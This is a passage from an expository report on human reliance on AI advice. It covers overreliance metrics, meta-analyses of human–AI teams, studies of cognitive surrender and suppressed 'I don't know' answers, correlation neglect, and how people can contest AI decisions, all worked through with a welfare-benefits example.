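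The labels also differ across the three schools of measurement that Raees and Papangelis describe. When a person and an AI make the same mistake, the traditional school, which ten of the studies follow, counts it as overreliance. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues, who leave this case out. The remaining two use a scheme by Federico Cabitza and colleagues, who call it "detrimental reliance". They also say an officer who corrects her own mistake by following the AI shows "beneficial over-reliance", which the other two schools would count simply as a success.

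For numerical judgments, researchers can calculate the *weight on advice*, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance between them:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the officer first puts a claimant's monthly income at €1,000, the AI says €1,400 and she settles on €1,100, the weight is 100/400, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice and 1 means she adopted it. (Raees and Papangelis's appendix inverts this fraction.) Like an agreement rate, the measure doesn't show whether she was right to give the advice that much weight. If the AI counted a wage twice and the true income is €1,000, any movement towards its figure was a mistake. A researcher who knows how large each side's errors usually are can calculate the best weight. For instance, if the officer is typically off by €200 and the AI by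 €100, and their errors are unbiased and unrelated, it is 200² ÷ (200² + 100²), or 0.8.

### Sensitivity and bias

A person can accept more drafts because she has become better at recognising good ones or because she has become less suspicious of all of them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, gives these two things separate measures. *Sensitivity* is how well she tells right advice from wrong, and *bias* is how ready she is to accept advice of either kind. If H is the share of right advice she accepts and F the share of wrong advice she accepts, the standard formulas are

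sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.64. A accepts 95% of right drafts and 70% of wrong ones, which gives her a sensitivity of 1.12. B's sensitivity is 0, because his two shares are equal. A negative bias means a leaning towards acceptance, and theirs are similar, at −1.08 for A and −1.28 for B.

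Suppose B's manager tells him to be more suspicious, and he starts rejecting 30% of drafts without getting better at spotting the bad ones. His overreliance rate falls from 90% to 70%, the same as A's. But he accepts only 56 of the right drafts and reverses six wrong ones, so his correct decisions fall from 74 to 62. A department that tracked only overreliance would think the instruction had worked.

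People can also make the opposite mistake of reading a higher score as better judgment when participants may only have accepted more advice. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, adding written explanations raised the score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The AI was right 75% of the time, so accepting more advice indiscriminately would also have raised the score. People did not get better at catching wrong advice, which they overrode in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them. Mishra and colleagues warn against reading the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, and the results look more like a change in bias than in sensitivity.

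*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) may contain another case. Relative AI reliance was higher with explanations that included examples than with explanations that only listed features, but relative self-reliance was lower than with no explanation. The two results can't strictly be combined because their comparison groups differ, but greater readiness to accept any advice would produce both.

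All these measures are reliable only when based on enough cases of wrong advice. A and B differed by only four of the 20 wrong drafts, which could easily be luck. If the AI were right on 98% of claims, an officer would have to decide about 1,000 claims to see 20 wrong drafts.

### What a rational person could have achieved

The usual definitions can also give contradictory diagnoses, as Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. When a person does better with AI help than alone but worse than the AI, the obvious conclusion is that the person relied on it too little. But researchers who examine such people's errors often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which they call overreliance. B, for example, would have done better by accepting every draft, yet 18 of his 26 errors were wrong drafts that he accepted.

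Guo and colleagues resolve this by asking what a perfectly rational person could have achieved with the same information. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. They then calculate four scores:

- The *rational baseline* is what a rational person would score by always following the AI or always following the human, whichever is better on average.
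- The *rational benchmark* is what a rational person would score by looking at each case and both answers, and choosing the answer more likely to be right.
- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the best score a rational person could reach if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- The *behavioural performance* is what the real person scored.

The gap between the baseline and the benchmark is the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case. Guo and colleagues use it as a unit and split the person's shortfall into two parts:

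reliance loss = (benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − behavioural performance) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases.

The baseline for the two officers is 80, because the AI alone gets 80 claims right and they alone get 70. Suppose that 20 of their 30 disagreements with the AI concern simple files and ten concern irregular ones, and that the AI was right on 17 of the simple files but only three of the irregular ones. A rational officer who knew this would follow the AI on the simple files and keep her own answer on the irregular ones. She would get 24 of the disputed claims right, 17 simple and seven irregular. Adding the 60 claims on which everyone was right gives a benchmark of 84. She would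 follow the AI on 20 of the 30 disputed claims, as often as A and B did.

A third officer, Person C, started from the same first answers and always followed the AI.

| | Correct decisions | Best possible at that reliance level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 82 | 84 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Person B | 74 | 84 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Person C | 80 | 80 | 1 | 0 |

B already follows the AI the right number of times, so telling him to trust it more or less would not fix his problem. He needs help seeing which files it gets wrong. C needs to know that her own answers on irregular files are worth keeping.

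Guo and colleagues measure the losses in points scored rather than in distance from the ideal reliance level, because the same distance can lower the score a lot or not at all. For example, if the person and the AI were both guessing, every reliance level would give the same score.

They applied the method to data from three earlier experiments. In one, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with AI help. They did better than either the AI or people working alone, but they accepted too much advice, and Bansal's team suspected that this overreliance had kept explanations from helping. The reanalysis confirmed the overreliance but found that it lowered their performance very little. Most of their shortfall was discrimination loss. In another experiment, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people trying to detect fake hotel reviews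 did better when shown the AI's accuracy than when shown a heatmap of influential words. Reliance loss was similar in both conditions, so the advantage came from choosing better when to follow the AI.

The method requires people's first answers and an estimate of who is likely to be right on each kind of case. If every case is unique, treating the experiment's own data as the truth gives the "rational" person the benefit of hindsight. Guo and colleagues used that generous estimate in their main analysis, then checked their conclusions against a stricter one that groups similar cases together.

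Their rational person can also choose only between two existing answers. As *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes, a person and an AI may arrive at an answer that neither proposed at first. An officer who puts a benefit at €310 and an AI that puts it at €250 may together find two errors and settle on €280. Every measure in this section is also harder to apply to a language model's output because, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* observes, that output can be partly right. An officer who keeps eight sentences of an AI's draft letter, corrects one and overlooks a mistake in another has neither accepted nor rejected the draft. Researchers can score each factual claim in the letter separately, but questions of tone or judgment often have no agreed right answer.

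### When people and AI beat the better of the two

A separate question is whether people choose when to trust AI advice well enough to make the combination worthwhile. The largest body of evidence on this comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses them in standard deviations.

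People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). On the measures these experiments used, relying only on the stronger one would have given better results on average.

That average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the two together beat either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments. Both tasks used the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate.

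| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and there may be a simpler reason. Someone who scores 55% on a question with two answers is mostly guessing. She will sometimes be right when the AI is wrong, but she can't tell from the case when that is, so even perfect judgment about when to trust the AI would help little. The reanalysis by Guo and colleagues supports this for Lai and Tan's similar task. Even the rational benchmark scored barely higher than the AI alone, and Guo and colleagues concluded that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI complement each other.

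The effect also depended on the task. Human–AI combinations lost accuracy when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as text or an image, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19), but with only 34 results it was not distinguishable from zero. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to what would happen in any particular office. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as in the welfare department.

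*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the analysis showed no overall effect in either direction for studies from 2022 and 2023, which gave some reason to think the losses were shrinking. The analysis team's larger update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Its October 2026 run again found that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, from 1,955 results in 420 papers) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The confidence interval for the second figure, from −0.52 to −0.18, overlaps the earlier one, so this is not evidence that the losses have grown, but it gives no sign that more capable AI has removed them.

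The update also has weaknesses. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measure of how the AI performed alone, so the less favourable finding rests on under a tenth of the data. AI agents searched for and selected the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability. The update includes only peer-reviewed work, so the AI systems studied are older than those now in use.

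The newer analysis revises one conclusion, about explanations. In the 2024 analysis they made no significant difference, but in the newer experiments AI help improved people's performance more when it included an explanation. This does not show that people working with the AI did better than the AI alone. Giving the person and the AI different parts of the task was associated with better results in both comparisons, with people alone and with the AI alone. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. The new associations are exploratory, and Vaccaro and colleagues say that only controlled experiments can show whether dividing the work causes the improvement.

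### Whether to defer to a much better AI

Selective reliance may still help when the AI is far more accurate than the person, but only if the person can recognise some of its errors. Schemmer and colleagues cite an example from earlier research on automation, in which the machine is right 99% of the time and the person 50%. They accept that always following the machine is appropriate if its errors are random, because nobody can pick out an error that has no pattern. If the errors are systematic, however, a person may be able to recognise the kind of case the machine gets wrong.

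Recognising some errors is not enough, however. On a question with two answers, a person who overrides the AI gains accuracy only if

share of wrong advice rejected × AI's error rate > share of right advice rejected × AI's accuracy.

Person A rejects 30% of wrong drafts and 5% of right ones. If the AI is right 80% of the time, her overrides correct 6% of decisions (0.30 × 0.20) and spoil 4% (0.05 × 0.80), so she improves on the AI alone. If the AI improves to 90% and she keeps rejecting drafts at the same rates, she corrects 3% of decisions and spoils 4.5%, which leaves 88.5% correct. Her skill hasn't changed, but her overrides now make the results worse than the AI's alone. At 99%, she would have to reject fewer than about 0.3% of right drafts for her overrides to improve accuracy.

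A person who is much less accurate than the AI overall can still improve the results. The drafting system from earlier sections is right on 98% of simple claims, 58% of difficult ones and 90% overall. Suppose an officer working alone gets 80% of the simple claims and 75% of the difficult ones right, for an average of 79%. If she accepts every simple draft and decides every difficult claim herself, the department gets 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 75%, or 93.4%, right. This works because she is more accurate than the AI on difficult claims, and because she or the department can tell in advance which claims are difficult. If a new version of the system reached 90% on difficult claims, her 75% would no longer help, unless she could find a smaller group, such as files with duplicate payslips, on which the system still failed.

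The argument for deferring to the AI also assumes that someone has measured its accuracy on the department's own claims. An accuracy of 99% in another city, where the paperwork is tidier, does not justify deferring.

Accuracy also weights every error equally. Vaccaro and colleagues note that keeping people in a process may be worthwhile if they prevent rare but very harmful errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average. Suppose an officer reviews only the refusals that a 99% accurate system drafts. In 10,000 claims, she reverses 20 wrongful refusals but also 40 correct ones, so the department makes 20 more mistakes than it would without her. Her review is still worthwhile if a wrongful refusal does more than twice as much harm as a wrongful payment.

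## How AI advice changes people's confidence in their own judgment

To use an AI well, a person has to judge how likely it is to be right in each case and whether she knows enough herself. The benefits officer can grant a claim, refuse it or refer it to a specialist, but she will only refer it if she notices that she is unsure. AI advice can impair her ability to notice this, because after reading a fluent answer she may feel that she knows it herself.

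Suppose a wrong decision takes up ten hours of people's time, while a referral takes one hour and always gets the right result. The officer should then refer any file on which she has less than a 90% chance of being right. If her real chance is 80% but she feels 95% sure, she will sign the file instead of referring it. Her errors will then take up an average of two hours per file, compared with one hour for a referral.

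### Taking over the AI's answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports the best-known experiments on how AI advice changes people's confidence in their own judgment. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that the output replaces the person's own reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over a defined task, such as a sum to a calculator, and keeps thinking about the problem.

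The three preregistered studies had 1,372 participants, including a small extra online sample. Each person answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Participants with AI access had a chat window running GPT-4o beside each question and could use it or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the AI give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short, confident explanation. The same question came with good advice for some people and bad advice for others, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the results.

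In the first study, 359 people answered questions in a laboratory. Those working alone got 45.8% right. Those with AI access got 71.0% right when the AI was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8%.

The second figure overstates the AI's influence because participants working alone missed 54.2% of the questions. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. People opened the chat on only 53% of the questions where the AI was wrong, so the fall was about 27 percentage points on the questions where they consulted the AI, assuming they would otherwise have done as well as those who didn't consult it.

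People with AI access rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for those working alone. Among people with AI access, confidence did not fall reliably as the number of wrong AI answers rose.

The second study gave some of its 485 participants 30 seconds per question. Without AI, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the AI at least twice, those with the time limit answered 71.3% of questions correctly when the AI was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. The time limit did not make people consult the AI more often, but it left them little time to work out which AI answers were wrong.

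In the third study, with 450 participants, Shaw and Nave paid some people 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after each question whether they had got it right. These people rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received from the AI, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of the AI's right answers, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Even so, they got only 45.5% of questions right when the AI was wrong, compared with 64.2% on questions without AI. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the study can't show which helped.

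Whether the participants stopped thinking is less certain. When people consulted the AI and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted following its answer as surrender, which happened 73.2% of the time across the studies. But this measure doesn't distinguish someone who copied the answer without reading the question from someone who worked through the problem, made the usual mistake and then found that the AI agreed.

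### Saying "I don't know"

The researchers in those studies did not measure whether participants would rather have declined to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Everyone received the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen questions to make the model fail, and its answers were nearly always wrong.

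In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
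| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI access answered more questions but got fewer right, so the AI must have replaced some correct answers with wrong ones, as well as supplying answers to questions people would otherwise have left blank.

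In Experiment 2, with no money at stake, people without AI rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average and got 28% of the questions right. People with AI rated theirs at 75.9 and got 10% right. A confidence rating is not exactly a probability, but people without AI had a fair idea of how little they knew, while people with AI did not. The abstract's phrase "nearly doubled" fits the confidence ratings when money was at stake (37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it). With no money at stake, confidence was about two and a half times as high with AI as without it.

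Under the payment rule, answering made sense only for people who were more likely to be right than wrong. Based on the averages from experiment 3, people without AI lost about half a cent per question and people with AI lost about 6 cents. Money made people more careful. They asked the AI less often (4.53 times out of six instead of 5.27 in that experiment) and got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would make people decline more often, but less so when AI was available. They found no reliable sign of this difference. Money raised the share of declined questions by a few percentage points in both groups, so people with AI still declined far fewer questions than people without it.

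The paper had not yet been through peer review when Capraro discussed it in IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*.

### What a deliberately wrong AI can show

Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI would get wrong so that they could distinguish dependence on the AI from sensible use of it. The two are hard to separate when advice is usually right, because people should then follow it and decline to answer less often. Because the advice in their study was nearly always wrong, they argue, the fall in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool.

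But the participants didn't know that the tool was unreliable. Someone whose chatbot usually gets film facts right has a decent reason to believe it about a uniform, so her mistake was not obviously unreasonable, even though it left her worse off. She needed to know that chatbots are weaker on visual details, because people rarely write these down in the text from which the models learn.

The experiments show that when an AI gives a fluent but wrong answer and people cannot tell it is wrong, they lose the doubt that would have protected them. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, or that AI makes people less accurate overall. The researchers also tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which were frequently right on all but the hardest question. If people had used one of those models, the same readiness to answer would probably have raised their scores. Marcoccia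 and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the AI is usually right. If they do, much of the change would be harmless.

Shaw and Nave gave people a random mix of right and wrong advice, which is a more balanced test. Averaging the two AI conditions in their first study gives about 51% correct, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. People did slightly better with an AI that was wrong half the time because they were wrong more than half the time without it.

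Neither team compared the AI with a human adviser, so the results don't show that people surrender to machines in particular. *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей, встановили учені*, a news report from the Ukrainian outlet Ракурс, describes a study at City St George's, University of London, that did make this comparison. More than 1,250 people made investment decisions with real money at stake and could revise them after advice from a person or an AI. Both kinds of advice changed their decisions equally, although most people said they preferred a human adviser. In daily life, the difference may be how often advice is available. A colleague asked about a uniform in an old film will often say she doesn't remember, while a chatbot will usually give an answer.

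### Whether people notice the effect

People who overestimate how well they do with AI are hard to warn because they see no need for a warning. The gap between confidence and accuracy in Shaw and Nave's data roughly measures this overestimation. In the first study, access to AI increased the average gap from about 20 points for people working alone to about 26 for people with AI. In the third, access to AI hardly changed the average gap, which was about 25 points without AI and 26 with it.

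The more serious problem, hidden by these averages, is that people's confidence did not fall when the AI was wrong. In the third study, people rated their confidence after each question. On questions with AI access, the average rating was 82.2, with no significant difference between right and wrong advice. But they answered 74.4% of the questions correctly when the AI was right and 37.7% when it was wrong, so their confidence was about 8 points too high in the first case and more than 40 points too high in the second. Confidence was still somewhat informative, since a rating ten points higher went with 22% better odds of being correct.

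People may also misjudge how their skills are changing. 24 Канал's *ChatGPT та Claude можуть послаблювати критичне мислення, виявило дослідження MIT*, another Ukrainian press account, describes an experiment by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). For four weeks, 67 people tried to tell real news items from fake ones, sometimes with an AI assistant. They did better with the assistant, but by the fourth week their results without it were 15.3% worse than at the start. About a quarter of them nevertheless believed they were improving. These participants may have taken credit for what they and the assistant had done together. The sample was small, and the account mentions no comparison group without AI, so something else may have caused part of the decline.

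Knowing the subject helps people judge AI advice. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes research on skin cancer diagnosis in which non-experts deferred to AI assistance even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. A clinician can compare the AI's answer with what she already knows about the disease. The benefits officer may be able to do the same when assessing ordinary wages, but may be closer to a layperson when assessing a fisherman's seasonal income.

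A welfare department could check for this problem by asking officers how sure they are before and after they see a draft, using a sample of files that someone later reviews. If confidence rises as much after wrong drafts as after right ones, the added confidence doesn't indicate whether a draft is right. It would also be a warning sign if referrals to specialists nearly stopped after the AI was introduced, while reviewers found as many mistakes as before in the files that officers would once have referred.

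### Why agreement can mislead

An officer often feels most confident when the AI agrees with her. How much that agreement should raise her confidence depends on where her own view came from.

Suppose she is right on 70% of claims and the AI on 80%, each claim has only two possible answers, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 claims they will agree on 62, with both right on 56 (0.7 × 0.8) and both wrong on 6 (0.3 × 0.2). When they agree, the chance that they are right is 56 ÷ 62, or about 90%. Given the costs described earlier, that is just enough for her to sign instead of referring the file.

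If she took her view from the AI's draft, they will agree on all 100 claims and be right on 80. Her agreement adds no evidence that the draft is right, and she should refer the file. She also loses the 38 disagreements that would have shown her which claims to recheck. If she copies the AI on half the claims and judges the rest independently, the claims they agree on are right about 84% of the time.

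The same problem arises without copying when two people, or a person and an AI, rely on the same evidence. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call it "correlation neglect" when someone treats an AI's recommendation as independent of their own information even though the two share evidence. For example, an officer and an AI may both conclude from one payslip that a claimant earns too much. If that payslip gives each of them an 80% chance of being right, their shared conclusion still has an 80% chance of being right. Someone who treats the two conclusions as independent will multiply odds of 4 to 1 by 4 to 1, get 16 to 1, and feel 94% sure. In comments carried by Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026), Bennouna compared this to an echo chamber.

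The MIT study behind that article is by Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. Their model treats evidence as a collection of cues. The overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has, and trust is the weight she gives to the AI's evidence, with 1 as the weight that involves no discount. For someone who ignores the overlap completely, the model shows when each arrangement is most accurate. Sometimes it is the person and the AI together, sometimes the AI alone and sometimes the person alone. The last case, in which AI advice does harm, requires

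overlap > 1 − trust ÷ 2

and an AI that is weak compared with the person. At a trust of 1, more than half of the AI's cues must be ones that she already has.

Even then the harm to accuracy is small. Under the model's formula, a person with a trust of 1 is at most about 1.4 percentage points less accurate than when working alone. Counting a payslip twice seldom changes which answer looks better, but it can greatly change how sure she feels. Correlation neglect is therefore more dangerous when her next step depends on her confidence, such as whether she refers a file or looks at a second document.

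Kong and colleagues also fitted the model to data from ChatBench, an earlier experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers first answered alone, then saw a response from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b and answered again. In the 2,199 cases analysed, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%.

The workers seem to have allowed for at least some of the overlap, though the data couldn't show how much. Their clearer error was giving the AI too little weight, only about 0.285 of what a rational person would have given it. The overlap was also low, at an estimated 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. Even if the workers had ignored the overlap entirely, it would have had to exceed 86% for the AI to do harm at their level of trust. The study explains well how false confirmation could arise, but doesn't show that it often does.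 An office where officers read the AI's summary instead of the file could have far more overlap than a quiz.

This underuse of AI advice seems to conflict with cognitive surrender. One difference that may explain part of this is that the ChatBench workers committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, while Shaw and Nave's participants did not. The findings also conflict less than they seem to, because the ChatBench workers still followed GPT-4o in 70% of their disagreements with it. Although they gave its evidence too little weight, that evidence was strong enough to persuade them in many cases.

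### False consensus in groups

Organisations often deal with doubtful cases by asking more people. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right in 89.6% of cases:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

If all three copy one AI that is right 80% of the time, the majority is also right 80% of the time, and the second and third reviewers add no accuracy. In a more realistic, intermediate case, one file in ten might contain something that misleads everyone, such as a duplicate payslip that the summary has already added in, while the reviewers err independently on the other files. Each reviewer is still right 80% of the time overall.

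| Three reviewers, each right 80% of the time | Majority is right | All three agree | Right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 89.6% | 52% of files | 98.5% |
| One file in ten misleads everyone | 86.9% | 73% of files | 86% |
| All copy one AI | 80% | 100% of files | 80% |

In the middle row, the majority result falls by less than three points, but a unanimous decision is wrong about one time in seven, up from about one in 65. A manager who treats unanimity as near-proof will be badly misled. Adding reviewers does not solve this, because even a hundred could not get above 90%.

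The calculation also applies to several AI tools that check one another. Language models may share errors because they learn from much of the same text. For example, GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, from three competing companies, all failed on the hardest film question, about the vehicle that a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. This is weak evidence, because the researchers had selected the question to be hard for language models, and models that all fail may still give different answers, which would at least alert the user. It is more dangerous when they all give the same wrong answer. In the question-answering study described at the start, teams that had begun with the right answer abandoned it far more often when two AIs agreed on a wrong one.

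A department can measure shared errors in its own tools without knowing how they were trained. If two tools are each wrong on 10% of files and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 1%. If reviewers find that both are wrong on 6%, the second tool is right on only 40% of the files the first gets wrong, not the 90% the department might have expected.

### Whether deferring is reasonable anyway

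One counterargument is that people should defer to a source that is usually better than they are. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender "is not inherently irrational" and may even be the best policy in some fields. The ChatBench data support this argument for a strong AI, since workers using GPT-4o would have done better to defer to it more. GPT-4o alone was right in 88.4% of cases, but workers using it were right in only 85.1%. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and GPT-4o's using the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in about 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy by 2.6 points.

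The same rule did 1.4 points worse than the real workers when the AI was Llama, which was right 78.7% of the time on its own. The rule used only the two numbers, while the workers could read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning. Reading the answer critically helped more with the weaker model.

Deferring to an AI also doesn't justify feeling more confident than the AI's record warrants. An officer who follows an AI that is right 80% of the time should be about 80% sure, and should still refer the file if that is not sure enough to decide. She can't reasonably follow the AI and then count her own agreement as a second opinion.

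The reply is weakest where an organisation wants several opinions. Suppose two officers, each right 70% of the time, vote alongside an AI that is right 80% of the time. If all three err independently, the majority is right in 82.6% of cases. An officer maximises her own accuracy by copying the AI, which raises it from 70% to 80%. But if both officers do that, the panel's accuracy falls from 82.6% to 80%, even though each officer is right more often.

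For a panel, the department should ask officers for their own view and not penalise them when it is less accurate than the AI's. For simple claims on which officers add nothing, the department could let the AI decide and say so in the letter, which would be more honest than naming an officer who copied the AI's decision.

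## What it takes to contest an AI output

A department that tells a claimant an AI decided her claim also has to give her a way to get a wrong refusal changed. Both the officer and the claimant may need to challenge the AI's output. The officer, who operates the system, can override a draft before it takes effect. The claimant can appeal only after the refusal reaches her, and she may then go weeks without money.

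The officer sees hundreds of drafts and may notice that duplicate payslips keep causing problems, while the claimant sees only one letter but knows that she has one job and one wage. Developers sometimes give the officer a way to contest the output but forget the claimant. In *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), which draws on interviews with designers and developers, one interviewee described contestability in decision support as letting the user overrule the recommendation. In his example, clinicians could send a patient for further review even if the system had not flagged the patient as high-risk. This safeguard is useful, but it doesn't involve the patient.

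Managers can also discourage staff from overriding an algorithm even when the rules allow it. The news outlet STAT reported that managers at the US insurer UnitedHealth set staff a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days an algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. The company has said the tool is only a guide. On a projected stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. If the goal was an average over many patients, staff could extend one patient's stay only by shortening someone else's.

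### Six steps

A successful challenge goes through six steps.

| Step | What the officer needs | What the claimant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that an AI was involved | A screen that marks what the AI wrote | A letter that mentions the AI |
| Seeing the grounds | The original documents beside the draft | The rule, the income figure and the documents behind it |
| Having time and standing | Minutes to check, and authority to change the draft | A right to appeal and a deadline she can meet |
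| Reaching a fresh reviewer | A colleague who reads the file before the draft | A reviewer who decides from the documents |
| Getting a change | The corrected decision goes out | The department pays what it owes |
| Correcting the error for others | Someone searches for similar files | Other claimants get their money without appealing |

Small losses at each step add up. If each of the first five steps stops 20% of the wrongly refused claimants who reach it, only about a third (0.8⁵) get a corrected decision.

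The fourth step is easy to get wrong. A reviewer who starts from the AI's summary will probably repeat the officer's mistake. A chatbot that changes its answer whenever a user objects isn't reviewing the objection, since it would do the same for a bad one. Reviewers also need to understand the rules well enough to judge the objection, and they may no longer do so if the AI has been applying the rules for them.

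### Designing for contestation

The legal scholar Marco Almada argued in 2019 for "contestability by design". As *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) summarises his view, people should be able to intervene during a system's development as well as after an individual decision. In the welfare department, advisers who represent claimants could try the drafting system on messy paperwork before its launch. They might find the duplicate payslip problem before anyone lost a benefit because of it.

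*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), by Henrietta Lyons and colleagues, analysed responses to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. The responses left open several choices that an organisation has to make: what people may contest, who may contest it, who answers for the decision and what kind of review follows. If the department lets claimants dispute the income figure but not the way the system reads payslips, it will correct the same error one claimant at a time. Some respondents doubted that individuals could challenge a system's design at all, because it is too complex and opaque.

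*Contestable AI by Design* (2023), by Kars Alfrink and colleagues, presents the most detailed framework, with five system features and six development practices drawn from earlier research. The features are built-in safeguards, interactive control over decisions, explanations, ways to request human review, and tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system. The practices include quality checks before and after deployment and oversight by third parties. The framework is a good checklist, but *Contestable Camera Cars* acknowledges that nobody had validated it and that it lacked examples practitioners could readily apply.

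Attempts to assess contestability are recent. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024) observes that most frameworks for responsible AI don't explicitly include the principle, and offers questions, but no score, on how users can contest a decision and how the organisation reviews it. In *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025), Catarina Moreira and colleagues propose a Contestability Assessment Scale, which combines more than twenty criteria into a composite score. A department with excellent notices but no power to reopen a decision could still collect most of the points, even though no challenge could succeed. The lowest score on any step would therefore be a better guide than the average.

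Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2021), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, argue that the design of a contestation process affects how fair people think it is and how satisfied they are with it. However, people might rate a process well on both if it treats them politely, even if it never changes a decision.

### Why an explanation is not enough

Suppose the refusal letter reads, "Your monthly income of €2,400 is above the limit of €1,800." This accurately explains how the system reached its result. The claimant earns €1,200, so she can see that the figure is wrong, but not that the system added up two copies of one payslip. She may send in the same payslip again and get the same answer.

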